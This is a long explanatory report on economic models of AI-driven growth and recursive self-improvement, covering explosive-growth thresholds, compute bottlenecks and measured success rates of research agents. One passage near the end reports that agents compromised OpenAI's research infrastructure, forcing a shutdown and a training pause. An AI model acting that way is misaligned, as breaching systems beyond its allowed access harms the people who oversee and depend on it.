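At odds of four to one, betting against Moll makes sense for anyone who puts the chance of such a year above 20 percent. The bar is actually somewhat higher, because the winnings would arrive in a much richer world, where an extra $40,000 matters less. The bet also requires faster growth than the argument behind it rules out. Moll would still win after several years of 12 percent growth, even though that would prove him and Imas wrong about double digits.

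### The reply from the fast-growth side

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, is the most direct answer to Jones. Its author, who heard him speak, accepts the model but disputes the timing, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. In the model, weak links slow growth because they are tasks done by people, who improve slowly. Once general-purpose robots can do them, the elasticity "ceases to matter". The author expects robots to match human workers around 2030. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon rewire an old building, run a kindergarten or care for a confused dementia patient at night, but the author thinks that by around 2030 AI will beat people at any of these tasks that growth requires. The post also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that learn across many tasks could have had much effect on them.

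Coey rightly objects that this model doesn't let researchers concentrate on the bottlenecks. But inventors have always had good reason to automate the most expensive human work, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already reflects their efforts.

A calculation supports the claim about timing. By ChatGPT's count, people still do 19 percent of tasks. To cut that to 2 percent in ten years, machines would have to take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the past rate. At a σ of 0.3, the formula for steady automation then gives growth of about 32 percent a year. So the model of Jones and Tonetti produces the fast-growth side's number if one assumes that side's pace of automation.

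*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed experts and found that their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. In an earlier debate, Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on GATE, gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance once AI does most human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that technologists and economists remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they start from different assumptions about the world rather than about AI.

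Proponents of fast growth still have to account for the investment it requires. For the economy to grow 32 percent a year, the stock of machines must grow about as fast. At today's ratio of $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, that would take more than 90 percent of national income, so each dollar of machinery would have to produce several times what it does now. Erdil and Barnett expect mass production and practice to supply much of that improvement, and the price of many goods has fallen as factories made more of them. The rest would have to come from research into better robots, chips and energy, so even broad automation may need research agents to reach the highest growth rates.

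## Growth models in which AI research speeds itself up

AI research is unusual because its product, a better AI model, may help design the next model. The strongest case that AI's economic impact will come from research agents rests on this feedback loop. AI labs and chip designers employ few people compared with the world's offices and factories, but if AI took over their work, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the resulting systems could then spread to every other kind of work.

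In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But improvements also get harder to find, so an explosion might not follow. Economists have begun to estimate which effect is stronger.

### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a rule for when growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate rises without limit in finite time. The rule is easiest to follow by starting with the number of AI workers that an economy can run. That number depends on how efficient AI software is, how good chips are and how many chips people buy. If it rises by 1 percent, the extra workers cause further increases in four ways:

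- AI does a share f_Y of the tasks in ordinary production. Output eventually rises by f_Y percent, and if people spend a constant share of output on chips, the number of AI workers rises by f_Y percent too.
- AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research, so research effort rises by f_S percent. Software eventually improves by f_S ÷ β_S percent, where β_S measures how quickly research gets harder. The same chips can then run that many more AI workers.
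- AI does a share f_H of the tasks in chip research, which improves chips by f_H ÷ β_H percent.
- AI does a share f_A of the tasks in all other research, which raises TFP by f_A ÷ β_A percent. Dividing again by labor's share of income, 1 − α, adds the investment that higher TFP brings.

Growth becomes explosive if these add up to more than the original 1 percent, because each round of increases is then larger than the last:

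f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

The β terms are exponents like those that Bloom and colleagues estimated, 3.1 for the whole economy and about 0.2 for chips. For AI software, estimates of past progress in algorithms suggest a value near 1. With a labor share of 0.6, the condition becomes:

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.54f_A > 1

| What AI automates | Calculation | Share of tasks at the threshold |
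|---|---|---|
| Production and all research equally | 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54) | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 1 ÷ (1 + 5) | 17% |
| Chip research alone | 1 ÷ 5 | 20% |
| Software research alone | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |

By this rule, automating a tenth of production counts the same as automating a tenth of software research, though production involves far more jobs. AI would therefore have to take over far fewer jobs to cause explosive growth by automating research than by automating production.

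Chip research counts five times as much as either, because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. (The ratio is "about ten" in a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. That is closer to the ratio between chip research and general research, which is 9.3.)

If AI did 13 percent of the work everywhere, chip research would supply 66 percent of the total feedback, production and software research 13 percent each, and other research 7 percent. These are shares of the feedback, not of output. An economy that used AI only for software and chip research would keep improving its AI but produce no extra goods. The rest of the economy gains only when AI also works in production or in other sciences.

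One way to measure research agents' economic impact is to count the output gained from having AI systems sooner. If agents bring a system forward from 2036 to 2031, their contribution is whatever the system adds to output in those five years. That amount depends on how widely people use the system.

Growth also rises disproportionately as automation spreads. At 8 percent automation, the terms add up to 0.6, so an extra 1 percent of AI workers leads to a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. At 12 percent automation, the total is more than 10 percent. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

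### A simulated singularity in six years

In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work everywhere else, and output becomes infinite within six years. The terms add up to 1.33, of which software research contributes exactly 1, so without the 5 percent elsewhere the economy would be exactly at the threshold of 1. Three quarters of the excess comes from automating 5 percent of chip research.

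Full automation of software research is a demanding assumption, given that OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The simulation also sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, which rules out weak links that would cap total output. With AI doing 5 percent of production, a thousandfold increase in AI workers would then raise output by about 41 percent (1,000^0.05), and each further thousandfold increase would raise it by another 41 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many AI workers on those tasks could raise output by only about 5 percent. In the simulation, output can become infinite only because the AI workforce does, so for most of the six years the boom might be hard to see outside the AI industry.

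Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, since new tasks keep replacing the ones that have stopped adding much. They warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to explode, and they describe their result as showing what is possible.

The 13 percent threshold also has to fit with history. Machines have taken over far more than 13 percent of tasks since the Industrial Revolution without causing explosive growth. One possible explanation is that earlier machines couldn't do research or most of the other work that people did. Aghion and his coauthors suggest another, that weak links held growth down, which might happen again.

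Anton Korinek coauthored both this paper and the scenario model that ends in 2030, but the two give very different impressions. In the scenario model's "extreme" case, AI takes part in well over 13 percent of all tasks, yet new ideas add almost nothing to output. The two differ mostly on whether AI will do research itself and how much the remaining human work will slow that research down.

### Whether research agents would run out of computing power

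Erdil and Barnett think that a shortage of computing power would stop the software loop early. They concede that if software progress depended only on researchers' effort, a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, would be about as likely as not. But researchers also learn from experiments, and training an experimental model takes a lot of computing power. Once AI had made researchers plentiful, the supply of chips would limit progress. Making more chips is physical work, and AI could speed it up only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and its suppliers, which would be a form of broad automation.

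They offer three pieces of evidence. Of the software fields they have looked at, AI has had the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, with both growing about three- to fourfold a year. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7, low enough to end a software-only singularity before efficiency had risen tenfold. Programmers have also been automating much of their own work for decades, with better libraries and lately with language models, without any explosion in research.

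Erdil and Barnett admit that none of this is decisive. Findings about factories may not apply to AI labs, and no one has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an inconclusive attempt by Whitfill and Wu to measure it.

A rough calculation suggests that the possible gain depends heavily on this elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Suppose they also make up a third of the cost of AI research, and that AI then supplies unlimited free researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. Total research effort could rise to at most 1.5 times its old level at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.6 times at 0.7, and 38 times at 0.9, with no limit at 1 or above. With β_S at 1, software would improve by the same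 factor. An elasticity of 0.7 therefore fits Erdil and Barnett's claim of less than a tenfold improvement, but a slightly higher elasticity would allow a very large one.

If the supply of chips stopped growing, AI researchers could also turn to methods that learn more from small training runs, as academic groups with little money already do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that labs have developed algorithms suited to ever larger runs partly because they kept getting more chips.

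### Forethought's three loops

The research group Forethought is more optimistic. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) define r as the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Because r is the inverse of β, an r of 5 for chips is the same as a β_H of 0.2.

For software, estimates of r from past data are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for a group of problem solvers. These figures count only improvements that achieve the same results at lower cost. Better AI software also makes new things possible, which raises r, while limited computing power for experiments lowers it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2 after both adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

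The estimate for chips starts from an r of about 5. It falls to 3 because researchers' thinking is perhaps 60 percent of what goes into chip research, then doubles to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models. It drops to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and then further because experts think current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

In chip production, robots would build the factories that make the chips. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, and any improvement in robots or their methods pushes r above 1.

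| Loop | r | Chance that it accelerates progress by itself | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 | about 50% | – |
| Chip technology | comfortably above 1 | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% | about 90% |

These are guesses from what the three call a rough research note. They assume that AI has already automated all the work involved, and they leave out regulation, cultural resistance and any deliberate decision to slow down, so the real-world probabilities would be lower.

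Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, who weren't replying to Erdil and Barnett, disagree with them less than it appears. Both groups put the chance of a software explosion near one half when computing power isn't a serious limit. Forethought's figure already includes a discount for experiments, but it is hard to know whether the discount is large enough, because today's data come from labs where the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. If AI multiplied the researchers a thousandfold, the shortage of chips would be much worse.

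Forethought is most confident in the feedback loop that depends most on physical work. Robots that build chip factories are a form of broad automation, so by Forethought's figures, acceleration becomes more likely as AI automates work beyond research. Erdil and Barnett could accept most of this but would still disagree about the order, since they expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work.

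Forethought's adjustments also affect the 13 percent threshold for equal automation everywhere, which rises to 18 percent if r for chip research is 3 instead of 5. The threshold for automating chip research alone then rises from 20 to 33 percent. If chips get so close to physical limits that r falls to 1, the thresholds are 28 and 100 percent. The low thresholds therefore depend heavily on chips continuing to improve as easily as they have since the 1970s.

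### How much better AI must make its own researchers

Cunningham and colleagues test for a milder effect than an explosion, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

1. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 percent more efficient algorithms (1 ÷ 6.5, where 6.5 is the slope relating scores to the logarithm of training compute).
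2. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing power for experiments each roughly tripled. So 1 percent more research effort has brought about 1 percent more efficiency.
3. An extra point can therefore pay for the next one only if it raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To pass the test, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

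The actual gain per point appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Passing the test would have required a ninefold gain over the same period.

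Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point. Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up their experiments, so a fourfold gain in people's own work means a smaller gain in research as a whole.

However, 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from helping little to helping a great deal, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each point would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

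The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If research inputs only tripled in that time, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and even the 9 percent average would exceed it. But research inputs may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs grew ninefold in a year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 31 percent. The result suggests that AI labs were probably below the threshold in mid-2026, but nobody outside them has the data to say by how much.

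In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. His forecast is about something different, since AI that could build its successor wouldn't necessarily build it faster.

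### AI that gets better at research but not at other jobs

The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop requires only narrow capabilities, so AI could get better at AI research faster and faster while making much slower progress in most jobs.

This could happen because it is easy to check whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. AI can try thousands of versions and learn from the results. It is much harder to check whether a manager handled a dispute well or a nurse reassured a patient, and there may be little data to learn from.

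In a hypothetical case, algorithms at first double in efficiency every twelve months, and each doubling makes AI 10 percent better at ordinary work. Later, they double every six months, but each doubling makes AI only 2 percent better at that work. Algorithms are then progressing twice as fast, while improvement at ordinary work has slowed from 10 percent a year to about 4 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term. It would probably produce striking results in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow. This fits neither of the main positions, because AI research would speed itself up but most of the economy wouldn't benefit for some time.

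The division may not last. A system built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn new tasks from a few examples, and could then learn ordinary jobs quickly. AI companies also link the two more directly by using revenue from ordinary work to buy chips for research. That revenue can finance the research loop even while AI has little effect on GDP.

### Why a burst of progress might not last

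Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. If that step became free, training would cost half as much, and further work on the step would save nothing more. Some steps can also only be improved so much. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found a similar pattern when AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found improvements much more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking the lowest apples on a tree. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is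 better evidence that such limits exist than of how much spending it takes to reach them.

Many algorithmic improvements also help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find good ideas that they couldn't use or even test. Local opposition to data centers may also limit the supply of chips. It led companies to cancel at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

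Better data may matter more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and improvements in the models themselves cut it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The models were tiny compared with those of leading labs, whose private methods may have improved more.

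Whether this slows the loop depends on the kind of data. Better filtering of web pages probably gives a one-time gain. But AI may be able to design large numbers of practice tasks for later models, and research agents could then produce the data themselves.

### Is AI progress already speeding up?

The most dramatic evidence concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

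A feedback loop might look like this, but other causes could produce the same pattern. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. By gw's account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect together, and the company had spare computing power for several larger runs.

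The explanation is plausible, though a backlog alone may not be enough. At the recent rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. Two years of progress at the old rate would explain about 0.04 of that. The old rate might have been unusually low because of the problems gw describes, and larger runs could account for the rest. If so, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a feedback loop would sustain the decline.

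Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practice tasks and get rewards for success. By the slope Cunningham and colleagues use, those 22 points would otherwise have taken about 30 times as much training compute.

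Capability scores show a weaker pattern. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 144.6 at the end of March 2025 to 158.6 in early March 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found no break in the capability indexes to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. But in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index, a record that Epoch AI's newsletter described as above the earlier trend. The best score has therefore risen at about 23 points a year since March, although a rate based on two scores is uncertain.

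Another LessWrong commenter, nostalgebraist, looks at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nobody credits them for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Each company may have had a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. This is a good reason not to count Anthropic's speed-up as proof of self-improvement, though it doesn't rule out some help from agents.

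Recent gains may also have been narrow. Epoch AI found that progress on most of its measures sped up around when labs introduced models trained to reason at length, but progress on a test called WeirdML did not. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs haven't trained their models for such conditions, and that progress sped up only on the kinds of tasks they had trained for.

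Google DeepMind's account changed within weeks. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment.

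In an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI is now doing work that the company would otherwise have needed more people to do. The October report is stronger evidence on speed because it includes measurements.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He also writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Capabilities can evidently rise a long way without enormous final training runs, which supports the case for the software loop. But Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps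 the most important resource" for AI research, and labs also use it to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Erdil and Barnett expect the shortage of computing power to occur in that work.

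## How much of research work agents can do, and what it has yielded

AI can speed up its own development, or progress in medicine and materials, only if agents can do the research. Erdil and Barnett expect agents to gain that ability late, after AI has taken over a large share of ordinary jobs.

### The tasks of a medical scientist

In their article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett draw their evidence from O\*NET, the US database of job tasks, which lists 14 tasks for medical scientists and rates the importance of each. They marked the tasks they thought AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, which includes writing, logic, mathematics and code. Six qualified: standardizing drug doses, teaching, writing journal articles, applying for grants, advising physicians, and working with health departments on safety standards. Of these, only standardizing drug doses is among the five tasks rated most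 important. The top-rated task is handling toxic materials safely.

Six of 14 tasks is 43 percent, or 40 percent when tasks are weighted by importance. Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, skilled use of a computer, or someone physically present. They concluded that much of research depends on working with one's hands or managing a complicated project.

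Erdil and Barnett call their labels guesses, and some look too strict. Only three of the eight tasks that failed are plainly manual: handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. The other five, such as planning studies of a disease or investigating how it spreads, mix desk work with laboratory work. An agent that can find data, analyze it and keep a project going for days could do part of each. Other labels look too generous. Teaching students and conferring with health officials may need only words, but the students and officials may want to deal with a person.

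### Which missing skills agents have gained

In 2025, Erdil and Barnett named four abilities that AI would need to do all of a researcher's job. It would have to operate ordinary software through its menus and windows, coordinate with human teams, manage complex projects over long periods, and handle physical objects.

Agents have gained the first ability, since they can now browse the web and operate digital tools. They can also manage long projects to some extent. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it still needs a good deal of direction. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take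 a person four to eight hours.

Evidence on teamwork is more limited. OpenAI's researchers now ask their colleagues for less technical help, apparently because agents are good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. One support team has stopped holding office hours. But people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Physical work has changed least. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field. One is a neuroscientist who implants sensors in the brains of rodents, where the consequences of a mistake by an AI system would be too serious. The scientists also said that laboratories and field sites are difficult settings for AI.

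The skills agents have gained are as useful in an office as in research. An agent that can keep an experiment going for three days can probably also close a company's monthly accounts. This supports Erdil and Barnett's claim that research and ordinary jobs require many of the same abilities, but it doesn't establish which AI will automate first.

### Why AI research might come first

Critics of the article argue that AI research, at least, could be among the first work that AI takes over, for several reasons:

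- AI researchers earn very high salaries. If the first capable agents are scarce and expensive to run, companies will use them where human labor costs most.
- Research tolerates failure. A surgeon who makes a serious mistake in one operation out of fifty is dangerous, but a researcher with one excellent idea and 49 useless ones may be superb.
- AI research is lightly regulated, while many other fields require a human to do certain tasks.
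- AI companies know the work thoroughly and own detailed records of how their staff do it. They can also simply decide to automate it before anything else.

OpenAI's spending fits the first argument. Its median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. A company might spend that on a researcher whose pay is in the same range, but not on a bookkeeper who earns $50,000. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models and a bookkeeper's tasks would need far less computing.

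The argument about failure applies to finding ideas but not to carrying them out. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, points out in his lecture *AI in Research & Development* (2026) that 98 percent is an excellent exam score, but a rocket will not fly if 2 percent of its system fails. It is acceptable for AI to be wrong about 99 of the hundred drug compounds it proposes, but it must get the dose in a clinical trial right.

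The last two arguments apply only to AI research. Drug research is heavily regulated, and AI companies know much less about running a chemistry laboratory than about training a model. The critics therefore have a good case that AI research will be automated early, but not that laboratory science will.

Adoption figures also suggest that researchers are early users of AI. At OpenAI, use of coding agents has grown faster among researchers than on other teams, though everyone there presumably has access to similar tools. In a study of Google's Gemini models, scientists made up a larger share of users than of the workforce.

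Research appears to be among the first kinds of work that AI assists, but it may be among the last that AI can do completely. Another criticism of Erdil and Barnett is that they mostly treat automation as all or nothing and neglect what people and AI can do together. If partial automation is worth a lot, research agents could matter long before they can replace a scientist.

### Sixty tasks of AI research

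O\*NET's task descriptions are too coarse to track how much research work agents can do. Its nearest match for an AI researcher is "computer and information research scientist", and the first task listed for that occupation is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". That description would fit almost anything an engineer does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list, with more than sixty tasks in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analyzing results, and communicating them. One task, for example, is to watch a training run and catch problems as they arise. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it:

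| Rating | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for instance by looking something up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

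The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it calls quite subjective. Their average would also be hard to interpret, because an AI research group may not need every task on the list. For example, people write memos to keep one another informed, but AI systems might share what they know in other ways.

OpenAI used the same six groups to sort the output of its coding agents. In January 2026, the agents mostly wrote code for experiments and research systems. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning, such as deciding what to study, was still a tiny fraction of their output.

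### How often agents finish a research task

The most direct measurements of research agents so far are OpenAI's November estimates of how often an agent finished a task without human help, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

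Success also depends on the kind of task. In October the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Monitoring mostly means noticing when something goes wrong, while serving code has to be fast and reliable and fit into a large existing system.

An agent that succeeds at 46 percent of tasks is far from being an independent researcher. If a project had five such tasks in a row, and the chance of success on each didn't depend on the others, an agent would complete all five unaided about 2 percent of the time (0.46^5). At 79 percent per task, it would do so about 31 percent of the time. In practice a person can step in after a failure, so agents are useful well before they can work alone.

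These rates need some caution. According to the September report, OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether each task had succeeded for its earlier figures, and excluded cases with unclear outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over and probably keep those they expect an agent to fail, so a success rate of 46 percent doesn't mean that agents can do 46 percent of research. But if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, the rise since March understates the progress.

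The amount of work agents do is even harder to interpret. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That measures running time, which could include many failed attempts. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI says its overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

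Automation also creates new work, because someone has to supervise the agents, and that work grows with their number. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a system it uses for training, then paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff tightened security.

### From a share of tasks to faster discovery

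In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones offers a way to calculate what partial automation is worth. His model treats a research project as a set of tasks. Three things determine how much AI speeds it up:

1. The share of the tasks that AI can do.
2. How productive AI is at those tasks for each dollar spent.
3. How strongly the remaining tasks hold the project back.

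The third is the elasticity of substitution, which Jones mostly sets at 0.5. If AI's tasks come to cost nothing, the same formula applies as for ordinary production, and a given research budget produces faster progress by a factor of:

1 ÷ (share of the original budget that went to the tasks AI can't do)²

About two thirds of research spending in rich countries pays for people, and one third pays for machines, buildings and materials. If all the non-human inputs became free and perfect, progress would be 2.25 times as fast (1 ÷ (2/3)²). If AI could do only half of the non-human tasks, with microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings making up the rest, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

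The results get much larger when AI also takes over work from people. The next table uses Jones's equations and his starting assumption that machines already do half of all research tasks. The last column gives his upper limits, and the others apply the same equations to less capable machines. In each case the improvement applies to all research machines, including those already in use.

| Share of people's research tasks that AI takes over | Machines as good as today's | Ten times as good | Unlimited |
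|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 4.1 times | 9 times |
| 75% | 1.8 times | 8.1 times | 36 times |
| 90% | 2.0 times | 14 times | 225 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least about half of the tasks people do, however intelligent it is. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If researchers can do less than half of their work on a computer, even millions of AI geniuses would fall short of a tenfold acceleration. The gain could be very large in fields like pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking.

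The speedup depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.7, the figure Erdil and Barnett cite for manufacturing, perfect AI that took over a quarter of people's tasks would speed up progress about tenfold instead of fourfold. Jones supports 0.5 partly with a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the elasticity in each of hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. But that study compared teams of people with different abilities, and AI may combine with people differently.

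He also argues that a computer can now do in about a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economists don't understand the economy a thousand times better. They still need good questions, good data and sound theories.

The model gives a surprisingly large gain when applied to Erdil and Barnett's list. If AI did the six reasoning tasks on it for free, and each of the 14 tasks took an equal share of researchers' pay, 29 percent of the research budget would no longer be needed. Medical research would advance about twice as fast for the same money. This assumes that scientists who no longer write papers can do more experiments, which takes laboratory space as well as time. Still, AI could be valuable in research even if it can't do most of the job.

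If all research sped up that much, the effect on the economy would be slow but substantial. Past data support elasticities of 0.12 to 0.3, which imply that doubling research input eventually raises output by 9 to 23 percent. Jones thinks a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than a tenfold one and would still matter enormously over time. After 150 years, growth of 2.6 percent a year would leave people about 50 times as rich, compared with about 15 times at 1.8 percent.

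He warns that weak links operate twice. Slow tasks hold back each field, and the fields that advance slowly then hold back the economy.

### From doubled output to a fifteenfold rise

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), by Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones, Lukas Althoff and others, draws on about 207,000 research sessions with Claude to estimate the possible gain in each field. The study divides science into 7,262 tasks and includes a survey of 528 researchers, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report.

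In the first scenario, scientists make full use of what AI can already do. It takes over 27 to 52 percent of researchers' hours on a new project, with a median of 38 percent. Output rises to 2.02 times its old level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

In the second case, AI does everything that doesn't require physical activity. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) puts the gain at up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. The Chinese report gives an upper figure of 16.

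If AI takes over half of the hours in every project, the same staff can finish twice as many projects. At the median of 38 percent, they can finish 1.6 times as many. By this rule, a fifteenfold rise means that people work only about 7 percent of the original hours on each project, while a three- or fourfold rise means they work a quarter to a third. The fields differ mostly in how much physical work they involve.

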